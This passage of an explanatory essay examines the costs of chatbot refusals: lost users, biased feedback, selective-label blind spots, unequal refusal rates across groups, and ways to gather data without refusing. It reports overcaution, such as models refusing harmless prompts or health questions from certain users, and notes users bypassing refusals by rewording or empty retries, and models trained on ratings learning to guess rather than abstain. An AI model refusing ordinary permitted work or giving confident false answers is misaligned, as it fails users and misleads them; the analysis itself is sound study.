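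| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, ordinary | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 29% |
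| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | unclear |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | unclear |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, ordinary | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | unclear |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | unclear |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | unclear |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | unclear |

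Seven combinations show a loss of roughly 3 to 17 percentage points, and six show no clear effect. The last column, calculated from Kireyev's estimates, is each loss divided by the share of refused users who would have written again after an answer. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, about 27% would have continued and only 14% did, so refusing lost about half of them. Where the effect is clear, refusals lost between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued.

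This column also changes how to read the result for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the study. The same calculation suggests that only about 2% of the refused users would have written again even if the model had answered, so refusing could have lost very few users. The model's loss of 0.2 points is therefore weaker evidence in favor of refusals than it looks. The interval still allows for a loss of a third or more of those few users.

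The estimated loss falls across the three GPT-4 versions, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8. This decline may not be real, because the intervals overlap widely and the conversations come from different months and partly different people. If it is real, perhaps later refusals were better worded, or users had grown used to them. The loss also depends heavily on the users, since the same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample.

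Users who send another message after a refusal are often still trying to get what they asked for. Kireyev had another model classify the non-empty messages that followed refusals, and found that 58% repeated or reworded the request, 20% used tricks to get round the refusal, and only 10% moved on to a new topic. In the GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, where refusals seem to increase the chance of another message, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Counting messages therefore probably understates how much ordinary, satisfied use providers lose to refusals.

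The method assumes that nothing else about the prompt both provokes refusals and makes people stop. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to triple the odds of refusal to overturn the estimate, but the other seven estimates are less secure. When Kireyev used a different model to decide which replies counted as refusals, the three GPT-4 estimates shrank slightly but stayed clearly negative, while the Vicuna-13b estimate became uncertain.

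A bigger problem is that the findings may not apply widely today. The newest conversations date from July 2025, all of them are in English, and many of the people on these sites were enthusiasts or testers. Above all, a person who abandons one conversation may open another an hour later. Kireyev did not measure whether users stayed away long-term, but cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failed exchange. That figure covers only customers who left, so we can't use it to work out how many stayed after a failure.

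Users who leave may go to a less restrictive rival. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from Arena votes that stricter refusals by proprietary models allow weaker open models to compete for risky prompts.

### Ratings from the users who stay

Even if no users left, refusals would affect training through ratings. If people nearly always prefer an answer to a refusal, a chatbot trained on their preferences learns to answer.

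The satisfaction scores in Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggest how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a system has a chance q of guessing correctly. With correct answers rated 3.8 and wrong ones 3.0, its expected rating for guessing is 3.8q + 3.0(1 − q), or 3.0 + 0.8q. Its expected rating for refusing is at most 1.9. Guessing is rated higher even when q is zero, so training on these ratings alone would teach the system never to abstain. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and prefers the false reply "State College" to being told that the system is unsure.

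Providers can train on more than user satisfaction. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, for example, also depended on safety. A provider could also reward accuracy, but it would need a way to check answers other than asking users.

Users exert the same pressure more subtly in ordinary conversations, by reacting to replies without pressing a rating button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such reactions in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. A provider that trained its system to repeat whatever earned praise would reward some of the answers it most wanted to prevent.

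Most complaints, however, were about poor answers rather than refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu and colleagues sampled, and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among those that drew praise.

One argument for answering is that an unsatisfactory answer gives the user something specific to correct. In 30 of 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, the user's second message contained some feedback on the first reply. If a user asks for the y-axis of a plot to be labelled, for example, the provider learns what the first plot lacked, whereas from a complaint about a refusal it usually learns only that the user wanted an answer.

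### How much the lost data is worth

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) describes two ways a company can learn from its customers. It can pool data from many customers to improve the product for everyone, or use one person's history to improve it for that person. A chatbot company does the first when it uses thousands of failed code fixes to help train its next model, and the second when its chatbot remembers how a particular programmer likes to write tests.

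A strong reason to answer is that the provider learns about individual users. It can collect forum posts about a new programming library, but those posts won't show how a departed customer organises their own project. Hagiu and Wright's 2020 working paper notes that products can now improve while customers are still using them. A user who leaves therefore gives up future improvements as well as the current service, and the provider loses the chance to become more useful to that person.

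The value of an extra conversation depends on how much the provider already knows. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026), which deals mainly with robotics, treats how long additional use keeps producing new knowledge as a central question. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's worked example, the tenth unit of data adds less than a tenth as much accuracy as the first. A provider therefore loses little when it misses a conversation about a familiar topic, but may lose a lot when the topic is brand-new. Both sides of the debate can therefore agree that early data is the most valuable, but they disagree about whether it is better to get it from users or from a forum.

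The best recent large-scale evidence comes from web search. In a 2025 paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to estimate what Bing would gain from more data. Their results suggest that sharing Google's search and click data with Microsoft may have only a limited effect on the two companies' market shares. But Bing already had a great deal of data, so the results are better evidence about adding to a large stock of data than about starting from nothing.

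The most recent version, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), gives more weight to habit and to what people believe about quality. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing, the users came to think better of it, and many preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed users' default to Bing, many did not switch back, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to inattention. If chatbot users behave similarly, most will probably put up with an occasional refusal rather than look for an alternative. But a user who tries a rival because of a refusal may never return.

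In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright also warn against exaggerating the cycle. They argue that a firm's advantage from data is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect, where a service such as a telephone network becomes more useful simply because more people join. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* quotes Hagiu as calling the belief that customer data leads to an unbeatable position "usually wrong".

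For chatbots, the number of conversations that refusals cut short may be small. In WildChat's ordinary GPT-4o traffic of 14,848 conversations, the model refused 540 of the prompts Kireyev studied. If each refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points, refusals ended about 41 conversations that would otherwise have continued, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000. A large provider would hardly notice this in its total volume of data, though it would notice more in the subjects where refusals are concentrated. The calculation also leaves out people who never came back to the site.

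### Is a chat worth as much as an expert discussion?

A defender of selective response can reply that the lost conversations were not very informative. A person who asks a chatbot about a new library usually doesn't know the answer, so they can report that a suggested fix failed but often can't supply one that works. A model could learn more from one forum thread where somebody who knows the library explains the answer than from dozens of chats that end in frustration.

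Training experiments by Liu and colleagues give this reply some support. They took conversations in which users had complained and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, use the complaints to rewrite the criticised replies. They then trained two small models on the rewritten replies. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's replies to randomly chosen prompts. Two models and two sources of conversations gave four comparisons on each test. The models trained on rewritten replies did better in three of the four on a test of short questions, but worse in all four on a test of longer and harder questions. Using complaints well is evidently difficult, even when users say exactly what was wrong. The experiment is only a rough guide to what a large provider could extract from complaints, because the models were small and GPT-4o-mini supplied much of the knowledge in both kinds of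 training data.

A small change to Taitler and Ben-Porat's model shows how much depends on this comparison. Suppose that each user the provider answers supplies w times as much data as a user who posts on the forum, instead of none. The data then grows as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + (1 − pₜ) + w·pₜ,

where pₜ is still the share of all users who get an answer from the provider. If w is 0, this is the original model. If w is 1, a chat teaches as much as a forum post and silence brings in no extra data.

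If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, four silent rounds are more profitable than always answering only while w is below roughly 0.15. Three silent rounds remain more profitable until w is a little over one half. The provider can therefore gain from a short silence even if chats are fairly informative, but it gains from a longer one only if it learns very little from them.

The result is much more sensitive to users leaving permanently. In the model, every user chooses afresh in each round, unaffected by earlier refusals. Because revenue in the example depends on the square of the share of users served, permanently losing about 4% of users would cancel the 7.9% gain from three silent rounds. Nobody has measured whether openly declining questions about one new topic for a few weeks would drive away that many people. Kireyev's estimates don't answer this, because they cover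 only prompts with some sign of risk and only one further message.

The value of w also varies with the reason for refusing. For a new programming library, experts' public discussion can replace much of the data the provider loses by refusing. When a model refuses a joke or a question about cheating in a video game, there may be no expert discussion to replace the lost chat. If someone asks for help with a violent crime, the provider may lose a user and a conversation by refusing, but it has little reason to want more training data on how to answer.

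## The case that refusing hides a system's own mistakes

A bank that rejects a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its accounts and the data for its next credit model therefore show the losses from borrowers who defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Employers have a similar problem, because they see how well people work only after hiring them. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision-maker can discover only the mistakes it made by accepting someone.

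The same can happen with a chatbot. If it gives bad answers about a new programming library, users complain and the provider learns of the problem. But if it refuses questions it could have answered well, nobody sees the good answers, and the provider may go on believing that its system can't handle the subject. This would be true even if refusals drove no users away.

### Learning only from accepted cases

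Computer scientists call the basic problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to Helmbold and colleagues, who in 1992 imagined someone learning to spot rotten apples in a packing plant. The learner looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it, and can find out whether it was good only by tasting it.

In the formal version, the learner sees a case x in each round and predicts 0 (reject) or 1 (accept). Each case has a true label y, but the learner sees it only after predicting 1. *Apple Tasting* (2023) judges a learner by its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in a given set. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the extra mistakes per round shrink towards zero. Regret includes mistakes the learner never sees, so a learner that rejects everything observes no mistakes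 even though its regret may be high.

For a chatbot, predicting 1 means answering, and a true label of 1 means that the answer would have been acceptable.

### How three answers can close a topic

Suppose a system can answer 70% of questions on some topic acceptably, but nobody knows this yet. It tries three questions and stops answering if fewer than half of its answers are acceptable. The table compares this topic with one where only 30% of its answers would be acceptable.

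| Good answers in three tries | Chance on the 70% topic | Chance on the 30% topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 34.3% | Stops |
| 1 | 18.9% | 44.1% | Stops |
| 2 | 44.1% | 18.9% | Continues |
| 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | Continues |

The system has a 21.6% chance (0.027 + 0.189) of abandoning the good topic. After that, it gives no more answers on the topic, so nothing corrects its estimate.

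The bad topic has the same 21.6% chance of passing the test by luck, but if the system repeats the test after every later answer, it drops the bad topic after about six more answers on average. Repeating the test also raises the total chance of abandoning the good topic to about 31%, because every new answer is another chance for its record to fall below half.

The system could instead answer one in twenty of the questions on an abandoned topic, chosen at random, and reopen the topic once at least half of all its answers there have gone well. The good topic would reopen after about three trial answers on average, or about 63 questions. Another unlucky run could close it again, but its share of good answers would eventually settle near 70%. The drawback is more bad answers on the bad topic, where every 1,000 questions that arrive while it is closed would lead to about 50 trial answers, about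 35 of them bad.

Whether a system should risk bad answers to learn from them depends on how much harm a bad answer does and how many questions are still to come. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derived the best policy when a success earns 1 − c, a failure loses c and a rejection earns nothing. If later rewards count for less, the decision-maker should stop accepting cases for good when the observed success rate is low enough, but be more lenient when it has seen few cases. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy never rules out accepting.

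In the example, suppose good and bad answers matter equally (c = 0.5) and the system started by treating all success rates as equally likely. After one good answer in three, its best estimate is 40%, so another answer loses 0.1 on average, and two more lose 0.2 in total. But both have a one-in-five chance of being good, which would raise the estimate to 57% and make each later answer worth about 0.07. The two extra tries are worthwhile on average if more than 14 questions will follow, so stopping after three is much too early on a popular topic. If a bad answer does nine times as much harm as a good one does good (c = 0.9), the same plan is never worthwhile, because even an estimate of 57% is too low to justify answering.

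### Blind spots that survive retraining

Real systems retrain one model on everything they have collected, rather than judging each topic separately. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies when retraining fails to repair a gap in that data. The paper uses "censoring" for cases that every later version of a model rejects, so that their outcomes never enter the training data.

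In their simulations, 100 new loan applicants arrive in each of 12 rounds, and the lender retrains after each round on the loans it has made. One group makes up 15% of the population. The researchers built the first training set without any members of this group who had repaid, so the first model learned that nobody in the group repays. The table gives results for one of the simulated populations. Its accuracy columns show roughly how often the model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one.

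| Policy | Accuracy on approved loans | Accuracy on everyone | Share of the group approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased start, no remedy | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0% |
| Unbiased start | 0.779 | 0.777 | 58.6% |
| Biased start, 1% of rejected applicants approved at random | 0.783 | 0.738 | 14.6% |
| Biased start, rejected applicants told what to change | 0.767 | 0.727 | 41.6% |
| Biased start, both remedies | 0.767 | 0.738 | 53.0% |

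Without a remedy, the lender never approved anyone in the group. Its accuracy on approved loans, the only figure a real lender could calculate, was slightly higher than that of the lender with no blind spot. A provider that measures its system only on the questions it answers could be misled in the same way.

Random approvals repaired part of the damage, but they work slowly for small groups. If a censored group makes up 1% of rejected cases and the lender approves 1% of rejections at random, only one rejection in 10,000 yields information about the group. Telling applicants what to change worked better, although the simulation assumed that everyone followed the advice. A chatbot does something similar when it refuses a question but explains which version it would answer. Users can game this advice, for instance by falsely claiming to be nurses, and the provider then learns little about real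 nurses.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far wrong retraining can go. In its example, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model is a single number θ between 0 and some maximum B. It gives each applicant the score θx and accepts scores of 0 or more.

With complete data, the best θ is 0, since a higher value would make the model's predictions more confident for the 10% by making them more wrong for the 90%. At 0 the bank accepts everyone. But if it starts with any θ above 0, it rejects every applicant of type −1 and sees only type 1, who all repay. Retraining on those loans pushes θ up to B, the opposite end of the range from the best value. The example is extreme partly because the model has only one number to adjust, so it can't predict a higher chance of repayment for one type without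 predicting a lower chance for the other.

Their remedy uses what the bank does know about rejected applicants, which is their features. For each one, it assumes that the chance of repayment α lies between some limits l and u. The expected error on that applicant is then

ℓ₀ + α·Δ,

where ℓ₀ is the model's error if the applicant would default and Δ is the change in that error if the applicant would repay. Because this is a straight line in α, its worst value is at l or u. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the worst value with a smooth upper bound, ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), which is easier to minimise. The bank retrains on actual errors for accepted applicants and on this bound for rejected ones.

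If the bank in the two-type example knows nothing about rejected applicants, so that l = 0 and u = 1, the remedy's formula gives a θ of about 0.105. Although this is close to 0, any θ above 0 rejects type −1, so the bank would still turn away 90% of its applicants. If the bank instead knows that the two types repay equally often, both limits become 1, θ falls to 0 and everyone gets a loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. In their lending simulation, the chance differs by at most 0.15 for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If an accepted applicant has a 0.60 chance of repaying, a rejected applicant one unit away must have a chance between 0.45 and 0.75. After 400 rounds of retraining, the average gap between the limits had shrunk to about 0.08, and the method had come closer than any competing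 method to the model that complete data would produce.

But a bank with a fixed cutoff can't learn the figure of 0.15 from accepted applicants alone. The main experiments assumed it was known, and another estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random, so the remedy reduces the need for exploration but doesn't remove it.

### Exploration in hiring

The best evidence that exploration can be worthwhile comes from recruitment. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) uses records from a large US company to compare its recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The first algorithm selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with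 the less certain prediction higher. Both algorithms updated their predictions as new results came in.

| Selected by | Share who were Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Prediction alone | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Many of the applicants whom the algorithms preferred had never been interviewed, so the researchers faced the missing-outcome problem themselves. They approached it in three ways. First, they checked whether high scores were associated with success among applicants who were interviewed. Second, they estimated results for the others from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which produced the hiring figures in the table. Third, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient screeners. Applicants whom only a lenient screener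 would pass provide some evidence about the people whom strict screeners reject. All three approaches favoured the algorithms over the recruiters.

The exploring algorithm more than doubled both the recruiters' success rate and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. Prediction alone had a hiring rate five points higher than exploration, so the study doesn't show that exploring produces the most hires, but it does show that an organisation can explore and still improve on its current practice. Nobody ran the algorithms on live applicants, and they could learn only from people the company had interviewed, so the results probably understate what exploration could discover.

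### Checking refused prompts without answering the user

A bank can't observe repayment without lending money, but an AI provider usually still has the refused prompt and can privately generate an answer for a person, a test or another model to judge. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, had far more unlabeled code samples than labeled ones, for example, so it built an automated grader to judge the edits its model suggested. A provider can also choose which refused prompts to examine first, much like the learner in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), who picks the order of the cases.

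Substitutes for users' reactions are good at catching refusals of plainly harmless prompts. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on neutral prompts about different groups of people in English and Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones, while Google's Gemini refused none in either language. Anyone could tell that those 169 refusals were mistakes without seeing a user's reaction. Private tests also work well for questions with a correct answer, such as exam questions, and for code, where a computer can run it and check the result.

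Checks by reviewers or another model work less well when the outcome depends on the user, such as whether a code fix works with a company's private software or whether patients misread a dose. If a topic appeared only last week, there may be no reviewer who knows the answer. Another model may also share the flaw that caused the refusal. If both models learned from the same outdated manual, the second is likely to reject a correct answer too.

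Some decision-makers can learn from the choices of others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the example of bail hearings. A lenient judge might release a defendant whom another judge would detain, which reveals whether such people return to court. Chatbots produce similar variation by accident. In Kireyev's data, the same prompt could get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. A provider therefore already has some of the data on borderline prompts that deliberate exploration would collect. The risk that mistakes stay hidden is greatest for prompts the system always refuses.

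Some of those constant refusals should stay. Answering one in twenty requests for nerve agent recipes would put recipes into circulation, and no gain in knowledge could justify that. Chien and colleagues warn that even in lending, a random approval can harm a borrower who then defaults and damages their credit record. Exploration suits abstentions and cautious refusals on everyday subjects, where a bad answer does limited harm and the user can recognise or correct it. For the most dangerous requests, the provider has to rely on private tests by experts and accept that it will never learn what a particular user would have done with the answer.

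### When some groups receive more refusals

A blind spot is more serious when it covers a group of people. A system that refuses one group more often has fewer answered conversations with that group, just as it has fewer on a subject it often refuses.

Researchers have found unequal refusals, though not in every model. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of invented users before multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% without a description. For less educated users, and for users from Iran or Russia, it refused some questions on subjects such as anatomy, women's health and nuclear power. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused almost nothing in either condition. Both models are now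 several generations old.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) ran a similar test on two newer models, using 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Compared with a user who claimed to be a white man, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse one who claimed to be a Black man and 1.8 points less likely to refuse one who claimed to be a Singaporean man. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so they look more like misunderstandings than safety decisions. The user still gets no answer, so the provider gets no data on how the user would have reacted to one.

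When users wrote in African American or Singaporean English without stating who they were, Gemma's refusals almost disappeared. But each dialect appeared in only one scripted sentence, and the prompts that stated an identity also mentioned the user's job. The comparison between stated identities is more reliable because those prompts differed by only a single word.

Other studies vary who a prompt is about. In *VISTA* (2026), which asked models about photographs, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions when the person pictured was Asian and 49.1% when the person was Middle Eastern. Qwen2-VL also had large gaps between groups, while the other four models refused at most 2.2% of questions for any group. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that merely mentioning a prominent identity group can trigger a refusal of a harmless prompt, which makes it harder to discuss those communities.

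Higher refusal rates don't always mean lost information. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models for hateful or demeaning text about 41 groups. Among the ten religious groups, models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Here, more frequent refusals protect the targeted groups better, and the provider loses little data that it would want to train on.

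Unequal refusals usually have a small immediate effect on the data. At the refusal rates Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for Claude 3 Opus, disadvantaged users would supply about 8% fewer answered questions than other users for the same number of prompts. The larger risk is that the gap compounds as refused users leave. If a quarter of them left after each round, a disadvantaged group that began as 20% of users would fall to about 17% after ten rounds.

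*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this process for errors in general. Members of each group leave at a rate that depends on how badly the system serves them, while new members arrive. In one simulation, the share of users who stay each round is e^(−r), where r is their group's average error, and each of several groups gains 50 new users per round. A group with a steady error of 0.1 would settle at about 525 users, and one with an error of 0.2 at about 276. Doubling the error nearly halves the group, so the group's errors then carry less weight when a model is trained for average performance.

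*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that what makes people stay depends on the setting. Users of a voice verification system stay if it classifies them correctly, whereas loan applicants stay if they are approved. Refusals resemble the loan case, because a user may leave even when the refusal was correct.

The 2018 paper proposes training for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. The developer chooses the smallest share of users that any group might make up, and training then limits the error for every group at least that large, without needing to know who belongs to which group. In the paper's simulation, this kept the groups at equal sizes. But giving a group's data more weight can't make up for answers the system never gave, so a provider whose system refuses nearly everything a group asks about some subject still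 needs exploration or outside judges.

### Code suggestions that never appear

The code editor Cursor shows how a provider can deliberately train a system to hold back. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company wanted fewer distracting suggestions. In their simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model learns to make suggestions only when it estimates that p is above 25%.

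The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. With the same traffic, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and been interrupted less often. The suggestions the model held back seem to have been mostly unwanted.

The reward for silence is zero whether or not the programmer would have liked the suggestion, which is the apple-tasting problem again. Two things make it milder here. First, the training method requires the model to act partly at random, so a suggestion it slightly disfavours still appears sometimes. A fixed cutoff would always block suggestions that score below it. Jackson and colleagues cite an outside analysis from 2022 that found Copilot skipped any suggestion scoring below 15%. Second, the programmer keeps typing after a silence, so Cursor could in principle generate the missing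 suggestion later and compare it with the code the programmer wrote. A chatbot user who gets a refusal rarely provides anything as useful for checking it.

Even plentiful data from real use can mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally sought the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, but later realised this could favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep. A system trained only on acceptance could learn to withhold long suggestions that people accept less often but value more.

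### Answers for approved users only

By checking who is asking, a provider can answer risky questions for some people without answering them for everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes such a scheme for security work. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning an attack, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Under the scheme, people who verify their identity are refused less often. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

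This is a cautious form of exploration, and OpenAI expects to adjust its safeguards based on what it learns from early participants. But it chooses those participants partly for their ability to strengthen cybersecurity, and restricts access to authorised internal work, so a security company can't pass it on to customers. TechRound reported that OpenAI may limit the most permissive access where it has less visibility, such as for customers whose data it doesn't keep. The company is therefore most willing to relax its refusals where it can observe the results.

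The resulting data can show how well a more permissive model serves professional defenders, but they reveal much less about a student, or a volunteer who maintains free software and never applies for approval. If approved users rarely misuse the answers, it doesn't follow that the general public would be equally careful, or that most of the public's refused requests were dangerous. OpenAI asks approved customers to report clearly defensive requests that its safeguards still block, and it can use those reports to correct individual mistakes. But it can't learn from them how many people without approval had equally harmless reasons for asking.

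## The case for obtaining data without refusing anyone

A provider that wants expert knowledge about a new programming library doesn't have to turn users away to get it. It can give each user the best answer it has, with a warning if the system is unsure, and separately take the hard questions to people who know the library. It can ask those people for help, pay them, or buy records of their past discussions.

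In the selective response model, a provider has to serve fewer people to learn more. If it could get the data without refusing anyone, it would have much less reason to hold back answers. Omer Ben-Porat, who co-developed the model, has also worked on ways around this trade-off.

### Offering hard questions to a forum

*From Competition to Collaboration* proposes a weekly exchange between a provider and a forum. The provider gathers questions its system handled badly, which it might identify from users' dissatisfaction or the system's own uncertainty. It submits up to 100, and the forum publishes up to 50 that suit its readers. People on the forum answer, comment and vote, and the provider can train on what they write. The provider also sees which questions the forum rejected, which helps it choose the next batch.

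The user who first asked has already received a reply, which may be wrong, so the scheme is better at keeping users than at protecting them from mistakes. It also raises a privacy problem because the questions come from private conversations. Before publishing a question, the provider would have to remove confidential code and personal details or ask the user's permission.

The exchange involves no payment, for two reasons. People answer questions on forums for free, out of goodwill or for reputation, and they may stop if they see the forum being paid for their work. A forum that depends on an AI company's money may also start to serve that company's interests instead of its members'. The researchers claim only that unpaid exchange deserves study, not that every such arrangement should avoid payment.

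The provider also doesn't share a full list of the questions its system handles badly, because the list would help its rivals, and the forum doesn't disclose its exact rule for accepting questions. The researchers ran a simulation to measure how much the two sides lose by withholding this information.

### What the simulation found

The simulation needed a number for how much each side gains from a question. For the forum, the researchers used page views. For the provider, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text:

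perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

Here P is the probability the model assigned to each word or part of a word, given the ones before it, and n is the number of these words and parts (64, taken from the title and opening of the question). A perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely continuations.

The study used about 396,000 real questions posted to five Stack Exchange communities, mostly Stack Overflow, in the year to July 2025. For each week, the researchers randomly assigned half of the questions to the provider's pool. Three small open models represented the provider: EleutherAI's Pythia and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. An automatic classifier represented the forum and accepted only questions that it predicted would be popular.

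Page views and perplexity were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.06, so a provider that submits the questions with the highest perplexity will have many of them rejected. It does better to choose questions by multiplying perplexity by the estimated chance of acceptance. A question with a perplexity of 60 and a 20% chance scores 12, while one with a perplexity of 30 and a 50% chance scores 15. The simulated provider updated its estimates of these chances every 13 weeks from the forum's past decisions.

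The researchers compared the results with an ideal in which both sides reveal everything and choose the 50 questions together. The ideal choice maximises the product of the two sides' totals, so a set that is useless to either side scores zero. Finding the ideal set exactly takes too much computation, so they tried three shortcuts and, for each side, used the highest total that any of them produced.

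| Model | How the provider chose | Provider's share of the ideal | Forum's share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Highest perplexity | 50% | 31% |
| Pythia | Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 63% | 70% |
| Pythia | At random | 16% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 | Highest perplexity | 38% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | At random | 15% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | Highest perplexity | 40% | 25% |
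| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 53% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | At random | 14% | 37% |

Taking the forum's preferences into account helped both the provider and the forum with every model. A provider that ignored those preferences left the forum worse off than if it had submitted questions at random.

The ideal is a demanding standard because it combines each side's best total, which came from different shortcuts, and no single choice of questions achieved both. The shortcut of having the two sides take turns picking questions gave the highest product of the two totals. The provider recovered between 61% and 76% of what that shortcut achieved.

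These percentages don't measure how much a model would learn, however. Nobody trained a model on the answers, and perplexity here depends only on the wording of the question. A vague question titled "GitHub uploaded file output trouble" scored 74, while a specific one about an error running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through Amazon's Bedrock service scored 70. The researchers assume that moderation keeps badly worded questions rare, but a provider that selected for high perplexity would still tend to pick the ones that remain.

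No real forum took part in the study. The page views came from questions that people had posted because they needed help, and volunteers may be less willing to work on a batch sent by an AI company. The results are more encouraging for new topics. The researchers' examples of questions with both high perplexity and many views were all about recent AI tools, where the provider and the forum wanted answers to the same questions.

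The exchange might also be hard to fit into today's forums. Its limit of 50 questions a week was small compared with the roughly 6,000 Stack Overflow questions a week in the simulation's data. But the site received only 969 new questions in all of September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026), so 50 more a week would now increase that number by more than a fifth. The forum might welcome the extra questions, but it would need enough remaining experts to answer them.

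### Questions posted by AI agents

In June 2026 the company behind Stack Overflow launched a test version of something similar, a site called Stack Overflow for Agents. It is for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as writing and testing code. According to Stack Overflow (2026), an agent first searches the site for a known solution. If there is none and the agent solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, which the person it works for reviews before publication. It can also post a problem it couldn't solve. Others who try a published solution report whether it worked.

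This deals with the privacy problem, provided the person reads the draft carefully. The user also gets help throughout, and the site collects records of where models fail and what fixes them. The company promotes these records to AI labs as the hardest data to generate artificially. But much of what the agents contribute comes from other AI systems, so it may add less human knowledge than an exchange in which experts write the answers.

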